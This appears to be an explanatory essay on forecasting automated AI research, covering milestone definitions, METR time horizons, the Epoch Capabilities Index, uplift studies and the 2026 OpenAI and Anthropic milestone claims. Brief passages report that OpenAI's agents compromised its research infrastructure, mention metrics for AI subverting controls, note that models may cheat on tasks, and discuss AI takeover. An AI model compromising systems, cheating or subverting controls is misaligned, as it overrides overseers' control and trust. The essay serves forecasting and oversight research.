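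An AI that clearly passed the test of deriving general relativity would provide strong evidence that AI can make deep discoveries. Failure would be much weaker evidence that AI can't automate AI research, because hardly any human AI researcher could have derived general relativity either. A forecaster who used this test might not count the milestone as reached until years after AI had taken over the research.

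Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a completely self-sufficient AI population as a milestone, so the test is survival rather than skill. If every human suddenly died, the AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely. They would have to run the power stations, repair the data centres, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

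The milestone covers what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle. If AI were clever enough to run power stations but no company had given it the robots, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate their own supply chain quickly once they can, and anyone who expects them to be slow disagrees with her substantively about the future. The milestone also matters to her main concern, AI takeover, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

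A self-sufficient AI population is much easier to picture than "virtually all cognitive tasks", but this definition also depends on a "what if" clause, and nobody should test it by experiment. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain. Nobody will be sure then how hard those people would be to replace, so the population could become self-sufficient without anyone being able to give the date. This milestone would also come much later than automated AI research, which doesn't require AI to run mines or power stations.

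### Easy to check or worth knowing

Questions are easiest to settle when the answer can be checked against a published number. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that earlier attempts to produce forecasting questions automatically relied on regular data such as weather and stock prices. Nobody publishes a daily figure for the automation of AI research, so forecasters look for a narrower event they can check. But the narrower the event, the more ways it can happen without the ability it was chosen to indicate.

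In 1984, for instance, a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a computer program called Racter. Anyone waiting for the first book written by a machine could have declared the milestone reached, although much of the text was nonsense and people bought it because a computer had written it. Metaculus's weak question has the same problem, because a company could train one system on the question's four tasks with much less effort than building a general intelligence would take.

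One remedy is to keep the test secret. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge devises tasks that the AI hasn't seen in advance. Companies can't tune their models to these tasks, and a judge can probe many more abilities than a fixed list can cover. But the result depends on the judges, so two panels could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and a forecaster has to predict the judges as well as the AI. A forecasting question based on this test can still pass the clairvoyance test, because "will these three people vote yes?" has a definite answer.

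Because this trade-off is difficult, some people defend the vague concept. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that AI can upset the assumptions behind schooling long before it satisfies every definition, so teachers would waste time by waiting for agreement on the word. Vague forecasts can also be informative. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The two definitions give dates decades apart, but both dates moved in the same direction. A loose concept can also absorb new knowledge, whereas people who set strict criteria are stuck with their guesses about which tests would matter, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, which seemed a reasonable choice in 2020.

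The opponents complain that a vague milestone lets everyone claim to be right. Cotra avoids the term AGI, which "practically begs to be watered down", because today's models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so a company can say that AGI is here without anything in particular having happened. Aguilera Briones adds that the choice of definition can affect company valuations and trigger regulation, which gives companies a reason to prefer one over another. The name ARC-AGI-3 can also mislead. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, warns that success on this benchmark does not prove AGI and expects that model to struggle with open-ended work in the real world.

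Replacing AGI with another grand term doesn't necessarily help. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* considers "transformative AI", meaning AI that sets off a change as large as the industrial revolution. Suppose the AI of 2026 sets off the change, but the AI of 2025 could have done so if people had used it differently. The definition leaves it unclear whether the 2025 AI was transformative, and the answer depends partly on the state of the world and not only on the AI.

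AGI is a poor choice of milestone to date, and anyone mainly interested in automated AI research does better to forecast that directly. AGI's defenders do have a good case for it as a topic of conversation, and for using it in planning that doesn't depend on a precise threshold.

### Three drafts of one question

"Automated AI research by the end of 2028" is a phrase, not yet a question. A first draft might be:

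> *Will AI be able to do AI research as well as people by the end of 2028?*

This settles one ambiguity in the phrase, between ability and use. A company whose AI could do the research counts even if it keeps its staff. But "as well as people" is still vague, and the clairvoyant would want to know which people, at what cost, and whether the AI has to match them at everything. A second draft replaces those words with a comparison and a number:

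> *On 31 December 2028, could the company with the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index send all its technical staff home for six months and still make more than 75% of its average half-yearly progress on the index over the previous two years?*

Now the question specifies the company, the people, the measure and the threshold, which comes from Cotra's 25% rule. What remains is the "what if" clause. The company almost certainly won't send its staff home, so the question will never have an answer that both sides must accept. A third draft asks about something that could appear in a newspaper:

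> *By 31 December 2028, will an independent evaluator publish a trial in which AI agents, without human help, redo 20 unpublished research projects that staff at one of the five companies with the highest-scoring models finished that year, using no more compute than the staff did, and in which a panel of three outside experts, not told who did which, prefers the AI's work in at least ten?*

The clairvoyant can answer this question by finding the publication and counting the panel's choices, and the trial would reveal the hidden facts. But either answer would still be ambiguous. The staff have already chosen the 20 projects, so the AI could pass without being any good at deciding what to study, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. A "no" could mean either that the AI failed or that nobody held the trial.

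The second possibility can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that AI will have the ability by the deadline at 40%. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that someone will publish a trial and an 80% chance that the AI will pass it. If it doesn't, companies will be less keen to take part, so she gives a 10% chance of a trial and a 10% chance of a lucky pass. These numbers are invented, but they give:

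chance of "yes" = (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10.2%

She could add a rule that cancels the question if nobody publishes a trial. The chance of a trial is (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 18%, so her forecast would become 10.2/18, or about 57%. With the same opinion of AI, she could publish a forecast of 10% or 57% depending on the rule, and neither is the 40% that a reader probably wants to know.

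## Choosing a measurement to stand in for the milestone

A trial with 20 unpublished projects would take months to arrange, and a single result wouldn't show a trend. Forecasters therefore tend to follow a number that someone already publishes regularly, and argue about what value of it would amount to the milestone. The most popular choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

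### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking progress over time. Models soon get nearly everything right, and their scores on the harder benchmark that replaces the old one aren't comparable, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR addressed this by using the time tasks take humans as a common scale for three sets of tasks. One set had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly between a minute and five hours long, and RE-Bench supplied seven AI research problems that take people at least eight hours.

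METR has since enlarged the collection but kept the method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the other times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
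2. METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on every task. A program marks each run, and reviewers check the runs in which the model may have cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

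The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
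|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

These values are close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. Marcus gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, since an employer can't rely on a worker who fails half the time. On the curve above, a 99% standard would cut the horizon from 16 hours to about ten minutes. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. That is a fair answer about the growth rate, but Marcus's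 objection still applies to the length of the horizon, and it matters most for research in which mistakes are hard to catch.

The name "time horizon" also causes misunderstandings. A time horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, and doesn't directly measure how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

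METR also compares the AI with contractors who have never seen the project before, so it warns that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

### The newest figures and their error bars

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's 2025 paper.

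Models did less well on the update's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure describes work that a program can check. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the AC, which is about coding, but a poor one for SAR, which also needs research taste.

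Even for checkable work, the measurement becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called such measurements "extremely noisy". To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If only a few tasks are that hard, one lucky success can move the estimate by hours.

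The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added some, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

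A small collection is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in the version it examines. METR has described the topics publicly, so a company could buy or generate training data on them. The model's horizon would then grow more than its general ability.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first objection is to the tasks, which call for little judgement because programs have to be able to score them. The AI also doesn't have to work with anyone else, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the surroundings rarely change unless the AI changes them.

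METR had listed these differences itself and rated its longer tasks for "messiness". No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. He also suspects that models have memorised some answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks.

Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human completion times. For the 97 HCAST tasks, METR had 286 successful attempts, about three per task, from engineers it found mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin says rewarded slow work. Human times that are too long would make the time horizons too long as well.

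METR's bonuses weaken the point about pay. An engineer who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and one who also beat everyone else got the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that averages four hours, an engineer on $100 an hour would earn another $100 by working an hour longer than necessary, but could lose the $400 speed bonus. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* even suggests the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to more profitable tasks. If the people who gave up were the slower ones, the remaining times would be too short.

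The small sample is less damaging than it sounds. Three people are too few to give a reliable time for one task, but random errors partly cancel when METR fits a curve to many tasks. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if everyone took twice as long as they should, every horizon would be double its correct length, although the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's authors has publicly defended the central findings.

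Witkin's argument about messiness is stronger. The 30% figure is from early 2025, when horizons were about an hour, so it is a poor guide to current models. But METR has also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. A researcher's code has to be clear enough for colleagues to build on, and a program that checks only the output can't test for that.

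### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, including some that have nothing to do with software. A simple average wouldn't work, because no model has taken all the tests and those that took harder ones would look worse. Epoch AI borrows a solution from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes:

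expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as other models link the tests. For example, suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 73% on the same benchmark, which puts it one unit higher. The newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is one unit above the newer model. A third model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is two units above the old model, even though the two have no test in common.

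Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that nobody has shown that a point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, the way a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but it doesn't show how much better. Unless points are equal steps, "progress has doubled in speed" has no clear meaning, which affects claims such as METR's estimate for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Hours seem a more natural unit, but they have a similar problem, because nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from 20 to 40.

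An index also reflects the biases of its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both fields, where training is easier because a program can check the answers. Progress in research taste may not have sped up at all.

Forecasters often convert scores on Epoch AI's index, ECI, into time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. ECI has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's 3.6. This only weakly confirms METR's figure, because the five-point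 rule comes from METR's own data. The two measures can also differ for individual models. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview, whose position on METR's graph alarmed people, was close to the existing trend on ECI.

### Asking people how much faster they are

A model can do well on tests without helping anyone, so some researchers directly measure uplift, or how much AI helps people. The best method is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly decide who may use AI for which task.

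METR ran a study in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. Their estimate implied an uplift of 1.25, while the measured uplift was about 0.84.

The result applied to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code thoroughly. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that the effect had changed. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, again with an interval that included zero. The method had also become less reliable, because 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without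 AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true uplift may well have been higher.

Surveys are easier to run, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were working up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had voted with little thought and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

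OpenAI put a more careful question to 101 research staff, asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person's uplift is about 1.7. This is far below 12, and it is still a guess based on a hypothetical trade. In another OpenAI poll, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The AC definition involves a similar choice, but for a whole staff instead of one assistant.

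### Watching the company itself

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Several come from a company's ordinary records, including how many researchers it has, how they divide their time, how the company distributes its compute, and what its AI systems have permission to do. Others concern safety, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how often it subverts instructions or controls.

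Capital share, the proportion of research spending that doesn't go on staff, is one of the easier measurements to collect, but it can rise without any automation. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on chips and $1 billion on staff, for a capital share of 80%. The share rises to 89% if AI lets the company halve its staff costs, but also if the company keeps everyone and doubles its spending on chips. Headcount is ambiguous too, because a company whose researchers have become more productive may hire more of them.

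Chan and colleagues want companies to track several metrics together. For example, if AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The most useful metric for dating a milestone is probably how researchers spend their time, because it comes closest to the automated fraction. But it needs careful interpretation, because a researcher who stops writing code and spends the day checking AI's code has automated the writing without gaining any free time.

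OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the most detailed figures so far. It estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Usage grew faster, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. But usage is an input, and a researcher can spend a great deal on agents whose work turns out to be useless.

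Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
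| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do. This effect can be large. Suppose agents always succeed on 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of coding jobs. If monitoring grows from 5% to 43% of tasks, overall success doubles from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), recorded notable growth in monitoring between January and August. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the success rate down.

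For the earlier report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and an estimate of how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those tasks had failed without a clear sign of failure, the published success rates were too high. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

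### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

Naam used these workplace figures to criticize the benchmark estimates. By his calculation, AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from ECI are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high by the same standard. Naam's figure for OpenAI is already partly adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

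He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is his answer to the objection that exponential growth will soon close the gap, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate.

Part of the gap may arise because the two sides time different people. METR uses contractors who are new to the project, while estimates for workplace tasks may reflect researchers who know the code. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's generally skilled programmers. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three at OpenAI, and from 41 to about four at Google. It could explain most of the gap, though Naam is right that it can't explain all of it.

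The choice of 80% also matters. A rough way to check this is to fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month. This check assumes that every task in a band has the same middling length, about 2.8 hours in one band and 5.7 hours in the other.

| Workplace horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
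| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figure for October matches Naam's, and its slow growth supports his argument. But at 50% success, the same data show a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, and newcomers' lack of context could explain almost all of that gap. These estimates rest on only two data points per month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

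The two horizons diverge because the curve flattened. In October, agents did only a little worse on long tasks than on shorter ones, as you would expect if success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. An agent that handles most monitoring jobs but fails at most serving-code tasks could have an 80% horizon of a few minutes, even if it regularly finished monitoring jobs that would take a person all day. Naam's 16 minutes is therefore a good reason not to leave an agent alone with any task that comes up, but it is a poor estimate of the longest work AI can do reliably.

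Workplace data also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers learn what agents can do, stop assigning tasks that agents are bound to fail, and try harder ones when a better model arrives, so success rates could stay level while the AI improved a great deal. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but METR had to choose tasks that a program could score. A direct test would be to pay outside contractors to do a random sample of OpenAI's workplace tasks under METR's rules, then compare their times with OpenAI's estimates. If the contractors took ten times as long, most of Naam's gap would disappear. If they took about the same time, METR's horizons would be far too optimistic as a guide to workplace research.

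## Judging whether a milestone has been reached: the 2026 cases

AI companies also set milestones for themselves, and in 2026 two announced that they had reached one. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, and Anthropic said in November that it had crossed a safety threshold for faster AI progress. Each company judged for itself whether it had reached its milestone, using evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't see.

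### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that the company would plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

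The deadline was precise from the start, but Altman had described the milestone only by a job title, and a human intern might be a student who tidies data or a doctoral candidate who produces a publishable result over a summer. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, an article that appeared six months before the deadline and drew on MIT Technology Review, described an intern that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. The system OpenAI later announced was less ambitious. The September definition puts the intern under human direction and doesn't mention discoveries. The article is second-hand, so OpenAI may never have promised that much, but anyone who relied on it was waiting for a different milestone.

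Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade. This is a fair objection to the procedure, but OpenAI's claim could still be true, and some independent evidence supports it. METR's 27-hour time horizon for public models is more than three eight-hour working days. If "a few days" means three, and "can carry out" means succeeding half the time, AI now meets the definition on tasks with checkable answers.

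OpenAI's workplace figures, published after the September announcement in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, are less favourable. Fitting a curve of the kind METR uses to the report's October success rates gives an unassisted agent only about an 18% chance of finishing a task that would take a researcher three working days. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and OpenAI's definition allows human help, which would raise the success rate. But the definition doesn't specify how much help the intern may have or how often it has to succeed, so systems that succeed 18% and 95% of the time could both qualify.

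Much of the evidence in the September announcement concerns how much work agents do. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

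More convincing evidence may come from the office hours that several OpenAI teams used to hold for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers had apparently found that agents could do this job, which is the sort an intern might do. Nobody had designed the change as a test. High-level planning, however, still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

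Nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled that it had missed the goal, because no test had been chosen in advance. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI could have given an evaluator sealed descriptions of 40 three-day projects and promised that its intern would complete at least 20, with no more than an hour of a researcher's time on each. The evaluator could then have announced any failure in September 2026. Without such a test, OpenAI was free to choose its definition after seeing what its agents could do.

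### The researcher due in March 2028

There is still time to settle on a definition for OpenAI's second goal, which has so far been described in different ways. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) describes a "fully automated" researcher. OpenAI's September announcement describes one that can "work under human supervision" to advance AI and help keep it aligned with what people want.

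A supervised researcher and a fully automated one could be very different systems. The supervised one might complete month-long projects that people choose and check, and a company using it might still need most of its staff. A fully automated researcher would also have to choose the projects, which takes research taste, and would come close to the AI Futures Project's SAR. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anyone estimating the probability that OpenAI will meet its 2028 target is partly guessing which of these systems OpenAI will count.

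OpenAI might also miss the date for reasons that have little to do with its models' ability. In July 2026 it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. A longer pause in early 2028 could delay an automated researcher that would otherwise have been ready.

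### Anthropic's threshold: two years of progress in one

Anthropic wrote its milestone down in advance, in much more detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force since July 2026, AI can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

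- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
- The doubled rate must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
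- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If compute still grew threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold.

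Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress. A discussion of an estimate of researcher uplift by Kwa describes one way the two can differ. AI may let a team write code for many more product ideas while the team finds good ones about as often as before. Its code output would then grow much faster than its progress.

The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). Readers noticed that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified the rate. The current policy also no longer uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. The new baseline is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed period because it requires someone to decide when AI's contributions became significant.

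An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, which resembled OpenAI's intern milestone. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. The company conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The version now in force has no entry-level threshold, so Anthropic no longer has to decide whether a model has reached that milestone.

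### The August verdict

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded in May 2026 that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up accurately.

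By its next risk report, in August, Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best public one. It had no plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the doubling threshold, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

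Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), reports that METR examined the evidence behind that verdict. The public report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

The August statement was correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was uninformative because it would also have been correct at 1.1. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An estimate with a margin of error would have given readers far more information than "not met".

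### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out whether its progress had accelerated, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything was likely to stop the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, code output and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

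The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also draws on the other evidence and estimates that the overall pace has doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Its estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

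The choice of models affects the result. Infobae notes that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Someone who plots only public models could conclude that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that progress has otherwise continued at its old rate.

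Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord makes a version of this argument. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If 5 of those came from one unusually large training run, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

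METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out, and nearly always found a rate close to double. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR's conclusion didn't rest mainly on test scores, which were just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

That may well be right, but readers can't confirm it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

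Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the argument either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's scores haven't accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

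### How much of the acceleration came from AI

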